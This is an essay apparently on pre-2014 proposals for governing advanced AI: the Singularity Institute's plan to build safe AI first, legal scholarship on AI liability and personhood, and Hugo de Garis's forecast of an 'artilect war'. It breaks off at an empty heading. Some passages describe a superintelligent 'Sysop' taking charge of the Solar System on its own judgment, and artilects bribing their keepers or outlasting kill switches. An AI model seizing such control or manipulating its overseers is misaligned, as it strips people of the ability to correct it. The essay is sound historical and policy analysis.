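# Proposals before 2014 for governing advanced AI, and how AI-risk organisations received them

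## The plan to build safe AI before anyone else

Between 1981 and 2013, a scattered group of lawyers, computer scientists, ethicists, officials and campaigners proposed ways to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through law, regulation, treaties, professional codes or public oversight. For much of that period, the best-known organisation working on the dangers of AI was the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit. Its founders instead planned to build a safe AI themselves before anyone else built an unsafe one. Their plan makes sense only under a particular view of how AI would develop.

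Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks a human can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

### Good's argument and the speed of takeoff

The classic reason for expecting superintelligence soon after AGI comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave humans far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely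 than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had left out the disturbing part. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The Institute took its name from "singularity", Vinge's word for the event.

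Good's argument doesn't settle how fast progress would be. If each machine designs its successor in half the time its own design took, the whole endless series takes twice as long as the first step. If each improvement is instead harder to find than the last, by enough to cancel the gain in ability, progress could run at a steady pace for decades. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman AI that is too fast for society to respond to, and a soft takeoff is one slow enough for society to respond. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the Institute's founders, debated the question in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff and Hanson something slower and more gradual. The difference matters a good deal because a legislature can respond to a soft takeoff while it is under way.

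### From hastening AI to making it safe

At twenty, Yudkowsky sketched an organisation whose first purpose was to build AI quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) named molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom, as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky saw AI as the way past that danger, so it had to come first. He proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself and use each gain in intelligence in the next redesign. He set the target at 2010 and preferred 2005. Volunteers would write the core software as an open-source project, a commercial industry would grow up around it, and a nonprofit with one or two full-time developers would start the work.

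In this plan, governments were mainly an obstacle. Yudkowsky advised supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to be ready to evade any regulations that passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, its tax filings gave this purpose until 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By September 2000, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of his plan obsolete. He now believed a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought, and in a note added to the plan he replaced the open-source effort and the industry with "a private research team".

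The word "Friendly" in the tax filings is a technical term. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. He concluded from this last condition that a designer must not rely on the AI's intelligence staying limited or on its believing something false, because such safeguards would fail in the long run. The designer also should not assume that anyone can forcibly constrain the AI. Ideally, the AI would act in a friendly way even if its programmers had defined friendliness wrongly.

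At this stage safety was an addition to the race, and Yudkowsky still saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not go to superintelligence at full speed. He changed his mind in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realising that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed everyone. Even after he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration, he wrote, he had not felt that failure was possible. He resolved to go no further until he knew positively that the ground was safe. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) posted an AI-generated history of the Institute's strategy, which quotes the organisation's own retrospective. According to that retrospective, the Institute began by trying to speed up AI, assuming that a more intelligent machine would be a more moral one,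 and turned to making AI safe around 2003.

The Institute still aimed to build AI after this change. In 2007 its stated purpose became developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and fostering a research community around it. In 2010 the purpose shifted towards developing the theory of such a system. The 2013 version, written in the year the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still included a clause about implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary", according to the Timelines wiki.

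### The build-it-first view

According to the build-it-first view, the best protection against dangerous AI is for a careful team to build a safe superintelligence before anyone builds an unsafe one. The argument for this view has several premises and depends on each of them.

The plan begins with the claim that a small team can make the breakthrough. In a paper on its aims, the Singularity Institute said that AI was probably a software problem that would be solved by new insight rather than faster hardware. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line far above the human level that sinks slowly as computers improve. The best AI projects of the day are peaks below the line, and AI arrives when the line touches the tallest peak. In this picture, the cleverest researchers win, and a nonprofit can compete if it can recruit them. In 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that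 the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality.

The plan assumed that the first superintelligence would decide the outcome, because a hard takeoff would put the leading AI too far ahead for a rival to catch up. Yudkowsky also argued that a world of many superintelligences, each ruling its own territory, would not last. Even if nearly all of them were benign, the creation of new AIs would eventually produce an aggressor, which would take everything that lacked an impregnable defence. He therefore thought it likely that a Friendly AI would become what he called a Sysop, a single operating system for the whole Solar System that would be unobtrusive until somebody tried to harm somebody else. He left the AI to decide whether to do so, since the decision depended on facts nobody yet had.

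The argument for this plan also depends on safety being a design problem. If no one can contain a superintelligence against its will, safety depends entirely on what it wants. One of Yudkowsky's maxims was "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost". He expected this part of the work to take at most a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of the AI, so a careful project need not fall far behind a careless one.

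If all this is true, the decisive step is to get the right design running first. Yudkowsky gave the Institute's reasoning in a talk that was online by 2011: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The AI-generated history under Dai's essay also quotes this talk.

Under this plan, governments would have little to do. Inspectors would struggle to find a few programmers with ordinary computers, and the programmers could leave the country. In a hard takeoff, there might be no time to pass a law after the first clear warning. Lawmakers could hardly require a design that its own inventors had not finished. And if the project succeeded, a Sysop would take over much of the work of keeping the peace. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment (deliberately giving up a dangerous technology), and a plus sign beside "selective support",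 which meant helping safer technologies advance ahead of more dangerous ones. How to deal with governments was still an open question in 2012. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, by the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser (2012), listed thirteen questions of strategy, including how safety researchers should interact with governments and corporations. One question at a workshop the year before was whether Friendly AI research was possible on a seastead, a floating settlement at sea.

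Yudkowsky described a case in which this reasoning fails. With enough computing power, crude methods such as directed evolution, which breeds programs by selection, would work as well as careful design. Making the result Friendly would then take most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped that work would finish first. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity might come through this with ten leading projects but not with a hundred, and that one would have to hope every competent project subscribed to Friendliness. There is a standard case for an enforceable rule when a precaution slows down whoever takes it and works only if every competitor does, but Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion.

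The turn to caution added a second difficulty, because a team that waits until it is sure its AI is safe may not be first. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, made this point in a comment under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who did the safety work first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in building an AI sooner if it ruins everything, which I think is consistent with Legg's point.

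 If both are true, the plan fails unless somebody slows the other projects down.

Wei Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004, thinks it would have been a bad one even if the technical problem had turned out to be easy. In the discussion under his 2025 essay, he argued that a small team working fast and in secret cannot trust its own checking. Cryptographers publish their security proofs for the whole field to attack, and some of those proofs have still turned out, years later, to rest on a false assumption. A commenter who took the Institute's side replied that someone was going to build superintelligence in any case. He conceded that a large international project would have fairer procedures, but he expected its result to be no better than that of the Institute of 2010, and probably much worse. Much of this disagreement is about governance, specifically whether anyone could have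 held the other builders back for long.

### A very small field

Hardly anyone else worked on these questions before 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, according to the *FHI Final Report*. Its researchers also studied nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and worried less about AI than the Singularity Institute did. In a comment under Muehlhauser's 2012 post, one of them recalled that his colleagues gave each step of the argument (AI this century, then a hard takeoff, then disaster) a probability between 20% and 80%, for a combined probability of around 10–20%. The wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* also lists the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and names two key funders for the period, the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn.

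The people trying to build AGI formed another small circle, which overlapped with the first. Ben Goertzel, one of its leading figures, called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. He became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007. The next year the Institute helped fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, and Google funded eleven interns to work on it that summer.

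The Institute's early funding was tiny. It announced its first executive director in 2004. In the winter of 2005–06 Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, and five years later Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched them up to $125,000. According to Timelines, the Institute reported that two former employees had stolen $118,803 in 2009. GiveWell (2010), which evaluates charities for donors, thought the risks of AI were enormous and regretted that many people laughed them off, but it did not consider the Institute a strong giving opportunity. By July 2022 a single funder, Open Philanthropy, had given the renamed organisation more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page.

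Most of the governance proposals came from outside these circles. In order of their starting dates, they were:

- **1981–2013:** Legal scholars ask who should pay when an AI does harm, and whether an AI could be a legal person.
- **1986–2006:** Advocates of molecular nanotechnology draft rules for their own field, a possible model for AI.
- **1989–2008:** The AI researcher Hugo de Garis warns of a war over "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than humans.
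- **2001–2008:** The computer scientist Bill Hibbard drafts regulation for superintelligent machines.
- **2001–2013:** Several authors propose review boards, agencies and treaties for AGI.
- **2004–2011:** Governments and research bodies write codes of robot ethics.
- **2006–2013:** Machine ethicists, who study how to make machines act ethically, call for oversight.
- **2009–2013:** Campaigners seek limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.
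- **2011–2012:** Goertzel proposes an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman AI that would watch over the world and hold back anything stronger.

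## Legal scholarship on liability and personhood for AI, 1981–2013

Most early writers on AI and the law were concerned with ordinary harm, such as a machine injuring someone or losing their money. Liability, the legal duty to pay for such harm, usually falls on whoever was careless or on the company that sold a defective product. Both rules become harder to apply when a machine does something that neither its maker nor its owner expected, so some writers asked whether the machine itself could be liable. For that it would have to be a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and duties and can usually own property, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so the entity need not be human.

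### From product to person

In *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (1981), the Israeli political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig sorted the harm that intelligent machines might do into four kinds, then looked for existing legal categories that might fit such machines. He credited researchers with having built, or proved possible, machines that learn from their mistakes, repair themselves and reproduce in five different ways, although much of this existed only as theory. McNally and Inayatullah quote the passage at length in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*.

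Lehman-Wilzig's categories run roughly from treating an AI as a product to treating it as a person. If the AI is a product, its maker is liable for defects. If it is more like a dangerous animal, its keeper is liable even after taking every care, because he chose to keep it. Lehman-Wilzig also considered slaves, whose masters answered for them in Roman law, and children, who have some judgment of their own but not enough to bear full responsibility. Next, the AI could be a legal agent, which acts on behalf of another person, the principal, who is liable for what the agent does in that role. Finally, if the AI is a person, it is liable for its own actions.

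The ladder lets a court start from rules it already has, but it also means that the more capable the machine is, the less its maker has to pay. A company that built a machine on the top rung would have little financial reason to worry about what the machine did.

*The Legal Rights of Robots*, by Robert Freitas, described two American court cases about autopilots. In 1975, a court decided that a pilot's failure to use the autopilot on landing may be evidence of carelessness. In 1981, a court inferred negligence from a pilot's switch to manual control in a crisis. Freitas thought these were the first cases in which courts had ranked a robot's judgment above a human's. That reads a lot into them, since a pilot who ignores a working altimeter is also negligent, and an altimeter has no judgment.

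McNally and Inayatullah, who did long-range forecasting for Hawaii's courts in the 1980s, predicted that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years. They admitted that people in government often questioned the credibility of an agency that paid for such research.

### An AI as trustee and as plaintiff

Lawrence Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked what a court would do with an AI that sought a particular legal status. His first test case was a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. He imagined programs taking over this role gradually. At first, a program makes a trust's investments, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return while a human supervises. Later, such programs invest better than people do, so those who set up trusts tell the trustee to follow the program's advice, and one human signs the papers for thousands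 of trusts. Eventually, someone sets up a trust without a human trustee to save the fee.

One objection to a program serving as trustee is that it has no money to compensate for its mistakes and cannot go to prison. Solum replied that it could carry insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee would pay. Punishment was harder to address. A program that cannot steal doesn't need punishment to deter it from theft. But if punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, it is unclear what punishing a program would mean, and Solum left that question open.

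The other objection is that an AI would lack judgment. Solum borrowed a textbook case in which a trust requires its trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, and then a revolution breaks out. He imagined an AI that keeps buying because the prices are low. A trustee may also have to be fair between beneficiaries or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. Solum found no category in American law for trustees permitted to run only simple trusts, so he concluded that an AI would need something close to general competence. Whether it had an inner life would not affect whether it could do the job.

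In the second case, an AI claims constitutional rights in court, for example under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Here its inner life matters a great deal. Solum considered the arguments that an AI must lack a soul, consciousness, understanding, feelings, interests or free will, and thought none of them could settle the question in advance. A court would have very good reason to believe the AI was conscious if both its behaviour and scientific knowledge of its inner workings pointed to that conclusion. He also rejected the argument that people own whatever they make, because parents do not own their children.

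Solum spent a single paragraph on the danger from superior AI. In what he called the "paranoid anthropocentric" argument, AIs might be smarter than people and effectively immortal, so they might take over if they became legal persons. He found this difficult to take seriously. But he added that if the danger were real, denying AIs personhood would be the wrong remedy, and "the solution is not to create them in the first place". This remedy is a form of relinquishment, and he did not suggest how anyone would enforce it.

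### Karnow's Turing Registry

In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), Curtis Karnow, a former federal prosecutor in private practice in San Francisco, designed an institution. He started from an imaginary air-traffic system called Alef, made up of many programs from many suppliers, which exchange data with aircraft and airports and change as they run. Alef might attribute a plane's sudden loss of height to a fuel problem when the real cause was a near collision. Or it might detect that proximity warnings sound long before a crash is close, and start routing planes nearer to obstacles.

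Karnow argued that two standard legal tests would fail after such an accident. The first, foreseeability, makes a defendant liable only if a reasonable person could have foreseen the type of harm that occurred. A general expectation that complex software will go wrong somehow is too vague to meet this test. The second, proximate cause, requires a court to pick out, from an accident's countless causes, those for which it is fair to make someone pay. In Alef's case the programs involved change from moment to moment, and Karnow thought no judge could separate them. Engineers could hold Alef to fixed rules, but it would then lose the flexibility for which people wanted it.

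His alternative was a "Turing Registry", which would work as follows:

1. A developer submits a program. The Registry examines which decisions the program can make alone, which other systems it can affect and how well it responds to remote instructions.
2. The Registry rates the risk. The more intelligent and versatile the program, the higher the rating.
3. The developer pays a premium that depends on the rating. A program able to interact with power grids or nuclear plants would cost a great deal to certify.
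4. The Registry adds an encrypted certificate. Because programs copy and alter themselves, each message they send must carry it.
5. Airlines, hotels and other businesses refuse messages without the certificate. Developers join because they would otherwise have nowhere to run their programs.
6. After an accident, the Registry checks only whether a certified program was in fact involved. If so, it pays, and nobody has to prove fault or proximate cause.

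Karnow acknowledged several gaps. People outside the network, such as households that lose power when Alef diverts electricity, might receive no compensation. The Registry might cap what it paid per program, site or event. The scheme would also work only if someone could estimate how often a program would behave dangerously, and he left that to the engineers.

### A trading loss that no one foresaw

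Suppose a hedge fund buys a trading program that learns as it trades. One afternoon the program reacts to sales by other firms' programs, they react to it, and the price of a bond halves in ten minutes. A pension fund with standing orders to sell if the price drops ends up selling near the bottom and loses $40 million, but nobody finds a bug.

The pension fund could sue the hedge fund for negligence. In most American courts it would first have to overcome the rule that a stranger who loses only money, with no injury or damaged property, usually has no claim. It would then have to show that the hedge fund was careless, that the hedge fund's program caused the crash and that this type of loss was foreseeable. A hedge fund that had tested its program and set sensible limits would have a good defence. Arguing that the loss was unforeseeable is a weaker defence than Karnow suggested, because it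 becomes harder to make once a similar event has happened. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, no trading firm could say that it had never considered the possibility.

In a product liability claim against the developer, the pension fund would have to prove a defect, but not always carelessness. Because the program ran as designed, the fund's best argument is that a safer design was available, perhaps one that stops trading when a price falls too fast. Courts generally exclude purely financial losses from product liability too, and they have long disagreed about whether software is a product.

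If the Registry in Karnow's scheme expects one $40 million loss per thousand years of operation by programs of this type, the expected cost is $40,000 per program per year. The Registry charges $50,000 to cover its expenses as well. After the crash, it finds the program's certificate on the orders and pays $40 million. With a cap of $10 million per event, the expected cost falls to $10,000 a year, and the pension fund bears the other $30 million. The Registry could also refuse to cover losses that spread through market prices, which Karnow treated as very indirect, and the pension fund would then get nothing. The scheme avoids the argument about fault, but the contract still determines who bears the loss.

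### Blame, agency and immunity

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias turned this difficulty into a general claim about responsibility. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. Normally a machine's maker has that control and passes it to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. If a machine rewrites its own rules while it works, neither the maker nor the user can predict its behaviour, so neither has that control.

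Matthias gives the example of lifts that learn an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall towards the minimum, but that doesn't guarantee any one passenger a short wait, and the system has to make errors to learn. In another example, a robot pet that has learned to gallop to save its battery runs into a child. Matthias thought it was unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, but that it would otherwise face a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can justly take the blame.

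The responsibility gap is real for blame but much smaller for compensation. A tiger's keeper must pay for any harm it does, however careful he was, and a legislature could apply the same rule to makers of learning machines. Matthias noted that a lift maker might be responsible for failing to warn buyers, and that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Philosophers soon applied his argument to autonomous weapons, where paying compensation does not settle who is to blame.

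In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argued that courts could treat a program as the legal agent of whoever uses it. A person who uses a program to buy goods would be bound by the deals it makes within its authority, as if an employee had made them. The program need not be a legal person, since Roman slaves made contracts for their masters without being legal persons. Chopra and White thought personhood might become appropriate for more capable systems.

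Agency law handles contracts well. In the trading example, it would hold the hedge fund to every trade. Injuries to strangers are harder, because an employer's liability normally depends on an employee having done something wrong, and it is unclear what counts as wrongdoing by a program. Anat Lior later defended the agency comparison in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) against rival comparisons with products, animals, slaves and "electronic persons". She combined it with strict liability, under which the principal pays without proof of fault.

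In "Open Robotics" (2011), Ryan Calo worried that liability would discourage manufacturers from making open robots, which run anybody's software. He compared them with the personal computer, which had flourished because owners could use it for things its makers never imagined. Computer crashes mostly lost people data, but a malfunctioning robot can break bones. Calo expected injured people to sue the manufacturer, which is easy to find and has money, and manufacturers to respond by closing their robots to outside software. He proposed a limited immunity for makers of open robots, covering what users did with them, similar to the protection that American law gives websites and gun makers. Under such immunity, injured people go uncompensated when the user or the software's developer cannot pay.

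### Nevada's driverless-car law

In June 2011 Nevada became the first American state to pass a law on driverless cars, Assembly Bill 511. Google had lobbied for the bill, which defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence", sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself. The law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules on insurance, minimum safety standards and testing, to confine tests to specified areas, and to create a driving licence endorsement for people who operate such cars.

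Under the rules that followed in 2012, a company had to post a bond of at least $1 million before testing. Two people had to be in the car, and a recorder had to save the data from the 30 seconds before any collision. Google received the first testing licence that May. A 2013 amendment, close to Calo's idea, protected a carmaker from claims over its car if somebody else had converted it to drive itself. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) notes that federal and state lawmakers were by then also drafting laws on domestic drones.

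Like Karnow's registry, Nevada's law required permission and proof of funds before the machine went into use. But it had the force of a statute, and it applied to cars, which are easy to find because they carry number plates on public roads.

### Losses too large to compensate

Hardly any of this work dealt with superintelligence. Liability works only if money can make good the loss, the claimant is alive to collect and the defendant can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its owners' expected loss is only $100 million a year. If the damage is human extinction, no case will come to court, and the threat of a lawsuit adds no deterrent beyond any fear the company's staff have for their own lives.

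The best defence of these proposals is that insurance and certification take effect before harm occurs. Karnow's premium is due in advance and rises with the program's intelligence, so it works as a tax on risky capability. An insurer that might have to pay a large claim also has its own reasons to inspect a developer and demand precautions.

Karnow's scheme works for risks that insurers can measure. Insurers estimate risk from past losses, and nobody has a record of losses from superintelligence. Once the Registry caps its payments, it has no financial reason to guard against damage above the cap. The scheme also relies on businesses turning away uncertified programs, so it would not restrain an AI still inside its developer's laboratory, which might be where the trouble starts in a hard takeoff. Karnow took the Registry's name from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which the Turing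 police stop AIs from becoming too intelligent, but his Registry would only have charged more for such AIs.

A stricter certifier, with the power to refuse certificates, would not need to price the catastrophe if running an uncertified system were illegal. But it would then be a licensing agency and have little to do with liability. The lawyers of this period who wrote about AI as a possible catastrophe, John McGinnis, Richard Posner and Grant Wilson, proposed research funding, review boards and treaties.

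A 2024 proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil would give lawsuits a larger role. When an AI causes a small harm that could easily have been an enormous one, courts would add punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen. Companies would then pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe made payment impossible. The proposal can work only if near misses occur and courts can estimate how close they came to disaster.

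### Liability and personhood by 2026

The older questions are still open. In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, Karnow (2013) again concluded that negligence and strict liability would probably not be enough to hold the sellers and users of autonomous robots liable, though he added that the drones of the day were not yet autonomous in his sense. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) reports that scholars increasingly doubt whether rules designed for human decisions and predictable causes can work for AI agents. In *Whodunit?*, Pearson (2026) calls the question of who is liable when an AI commits a crime or a civil wrong "a largely unpaved area of the law".

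Courts have nevertheless begun to fit AI into existing categories. Pearson cites a 2024 decision by a federal court in California that the software company Workday could be liable for discrimination by its AI hiring tools. The court reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring. Chopra and White had instead given the role of agent to the program.

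Product liability is also expanding to cover more software. Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work?*, points to a case against Snap over a feature that displayed a phone's speed and led to car crashes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after a teenage user's suicide. The European Union's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

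Lawmakers have moved away from legal personhood for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance and, as *Tool or Colleague?* quotes the resolution, "a specific legal status for robots in the long run". The register and insurance were close to what Karnow had described two decades earlier, but the legal status drew the criticism, and the EU never created it. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that deny personhood to AI. Chesterman (2020) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* that supporters of personhood usually argue from convenience, by comparing AI systems with companies, whereas Solum's second case rested on what the AI itself might be owed.

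The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 and concerned with catastrophic AI, took up the subject in July 2026, when it published Tsalidis's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*. Tsalidis says developers argue that state product liability laws do not apply to their models. He wants the most powerful systems to come under the same rules as cars, medicines and power tools, which would put them at the lowest level of Lehman-Wilzig's scheme, where the maker is liable.

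## Hugo de Garis's warning of a war over superintelligent machines, 1989–2008

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist who built what he called artificial brains, asked whether people should create superintelligent machines at all. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. He called the resulting machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and asked for a world conference on the "artilect debate".

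### What the conference was to settle

The debate was about whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species on Earth, and so whether to let anyone build artilects. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), a companion paper written in May 1989, de Garis considered a worldwide ban on development "beyond an agreed point", or at least a moratorium, and asked whether a ban should last forever. He also asked whether artilects, if built, should be free to redesign themselves.

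He saw that a ban would need an enforcer. Military powers would say they could not stop because the other side might build smarter robot soldiers. He therefore called for a "skeleton world government" within a generation, and thought that better telecommunications and a common world language made this less naive than it sounded. The paper doesn't explain why rival powers would submit to such a government. De Garis later wrote a book about creating a global state, according to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*.

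The idea that the dispute would end in a war killing billions soon overshadowed the conference proposal. De Garis set out this idea in a book draft in 2001, a published book in 2005 and a short paper for an AGI conference in 2008.

### The hardware figures

In the 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimated that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits per second. It has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, and each connection signals at up to 10 bits per second. For the machine, he extended Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every year or two) to about 2020, when a single atom would store one bit. A handheld object contains about 10²⁴ atoms, so if each can switch in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, the object processes 10³⁹ bits per second. De Garis gave the figure as roughly 10⁴⁰, which is 10²⁴ times the brain's rate. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach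 10⁵².

De Garis described this as proof that artilects would have mental capacities trillions of trillions of times greater than a human's, but he had compared only switching speeds. His own paper contains a counterexample, since the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to his figure for the brain and were nowhere near intelligent. He expected molecular robots to explore the brain and supply the missing knowledge. Neither those robots nor memory that stores one bit per atom is in use in 2026.

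The forecast of war does not depend on these numbers, because a machine somewhat more capable than the best human experts would raise the same question about who is in charge.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis expected humanity to split into three camps. One camp, the Cosmists, wants to build artilects, and he gave them arguments based on human curiosity, the smallness of human affairs in a vast universe and the appeal of a religion compatible with science. Their strongest argument is a story in his book draft, *The Artilect War* (de Garis 2001). A godlike visitor reaches Earth three billion years ago and alters the DNA of all bacteria so that nothing multicellular can ever evolve, including animals and people, and Beethoven's Ninth is never written. De Garis acknowledged that the rise of multicellular life was "no picnic for the bacteria", but argued that if preventing it would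 have been a tragedy, so would a decision to halt evolution at the human level.

The analogy is weak because bacteria, unlike people, had no plans or attachments to lose. One can regret what the visitor did and still object to killing people. The story also rests on the assumption that artilects would produce something valuable enough to justify the killing, and de Garis admitted that humans are too limited to know what that might be.

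Terrans want nobody to build artilects. Their case rests partly on de Garis's own method, which he called evolutionary engineering. A program produces many circuits, tests them, keeps the best, mutates those and repeats the process. The result may work well, but he usually didn't try to find out how. Nobody could guarantee how an artilect bred this way would behave, especially if it kept modifying itself, and a factory test might itself be fatal. Terrans would also object that Cosmists are risking the lives of people who never consented.

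This part of the argument still applies, because although developers now train neural networks rather than breed them, they cannot reliably predict from a network's internal structure what it will do in a new situation. The argument also directly challenges the build-it-first view. Yudkowsky had conceded that his plan would be in trouble if directed evolution worked as well as careful design, and de Garis thought that only directed evolution would work. If he was right, no team could produce a safe design, however careful it was, and people would have to stop building such machines or accept the risk.

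Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. De Garis called it naive to expect everyone to do this gradually, with nobody left behind to be afraid, because people would convert at different speeds. He imagined a mother who adds a computer the size of a grain of sugar to her baby's brain. The grain has trillions of times the brain's capacity, so the child spends about a trillionth of its thought on anything human, and Terrans cannot tell it from an ordinary child. The hardware figures matter here because an implant that merely improved someone's memory would not have this effect.

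### Why he thought compromise would fail

De Garis objected to the compromise of limiting how intelligent machines may become. He expected every institution to want its computers to be just a little smarter, a drift he called "creeping Cosmism". A country that respected the limit, such as Japan, would lose sales to one that didn't, such as Korea or China. And once a researcher could build an artilect in a basement, democracies would have to spy on their citizens to enforce the limit.

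He also doubted the technical safeguards that readers suggested. A kill switch might work on one isolated machine, he argued, but switching off a network on which the economy depended would do too much damage. An artilect without access to weapons could still bribe its keepers, for example with a cure for cancer. In 1990 de Garis had thought that the Cosmists might avoid a war by building their artilects on a distant planet. By 2001 he expected the Terrans to hunt down any such colony, because the artilects could come back.

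These are good reasons to expect that some people would evade a limit, but weaker reasons to expect that both sides would rather fight than live with an imperfect one. Governments have lived with imperfect limits on nuclear weapons for decades. De Garis's argument depends on there being two camps that give no weight to each other's hopes and fears, yet he reported that most people he met were, like him, "highly ambivalent".

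### The first strike

In the 2001 draft, the war comes at the end of a long political process. As household robots improve, governments appoint advisory boards, and extremists sabotage companies and murder their chiefs. After a machine does something terrible, such as poisoning its owners, the United Nations tries to ban artilects above a safe level. Countries that hold out may face an embargo, and eventually they give in. Several hundred Cosmists leave for the asteroid belt, perhaps disguised as a mining company or a religious order, and develop weapons to use if Earth discovers them. In the 2008 version, the Terrans instead seize a world government in a coup and start a purge, and the Cosmists, who expected this, hit back.

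In both versions the Terrans must act before the artilects are finished. De Garis gave them about an even chance against the Cosmists, who are only human, and no chance against finished artilects. The Terrans would consider a few million deaths justified if they saved billions of people.

His own figures make that reasoning doubtful. Suppose ten billion people are alive, a strike has a 50% chance of preventing artilects, and artilects, if built, would exterminate humanity with probability *p*. A strike that kills five million people saves lives on average if *p* is above about one in a thousand, but if it starts a war that kills five billion, *p* has to be above two-thirds. De Garis told one critic that the chance of extermination "may be remote". Terrans who believed his forecast of billions of deaths would therefore have a strong reason not to strike, unless they valued the survival of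 the species far above the number of lives lost. The war is easier to explain if the Terrans wrongly expected it to be short.

De Garis's war would also require armies, and although disagreements over abortion have led to bombings and murders in the United States, neither side commands a military. De Garis compared the artilect dispute to the one between capitalism and communism, but in that dispute the two heavily armed superpowers never fought each other directly, although their proxies killed millions. A war between states over AI is easier to imagine, and Bill Hibbard feared a "national security war over AI". In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, if necessary by attacking its data centres. Such an attack would have the same timing as the first strike in de Garis's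 scenario, but its motive would be fear of the rival.

The war also depends on a soft takeoff. De Garis used the term "climbing time" for the period between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and when it shoots upward. He thought that if this took less than about five years, the camps would have no time to form and there would be no artilect war. He guessed that the climb would take at least ten years and would not begin before 2030. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, in which the Terrans would have no time to organise.

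### Where the billions come from

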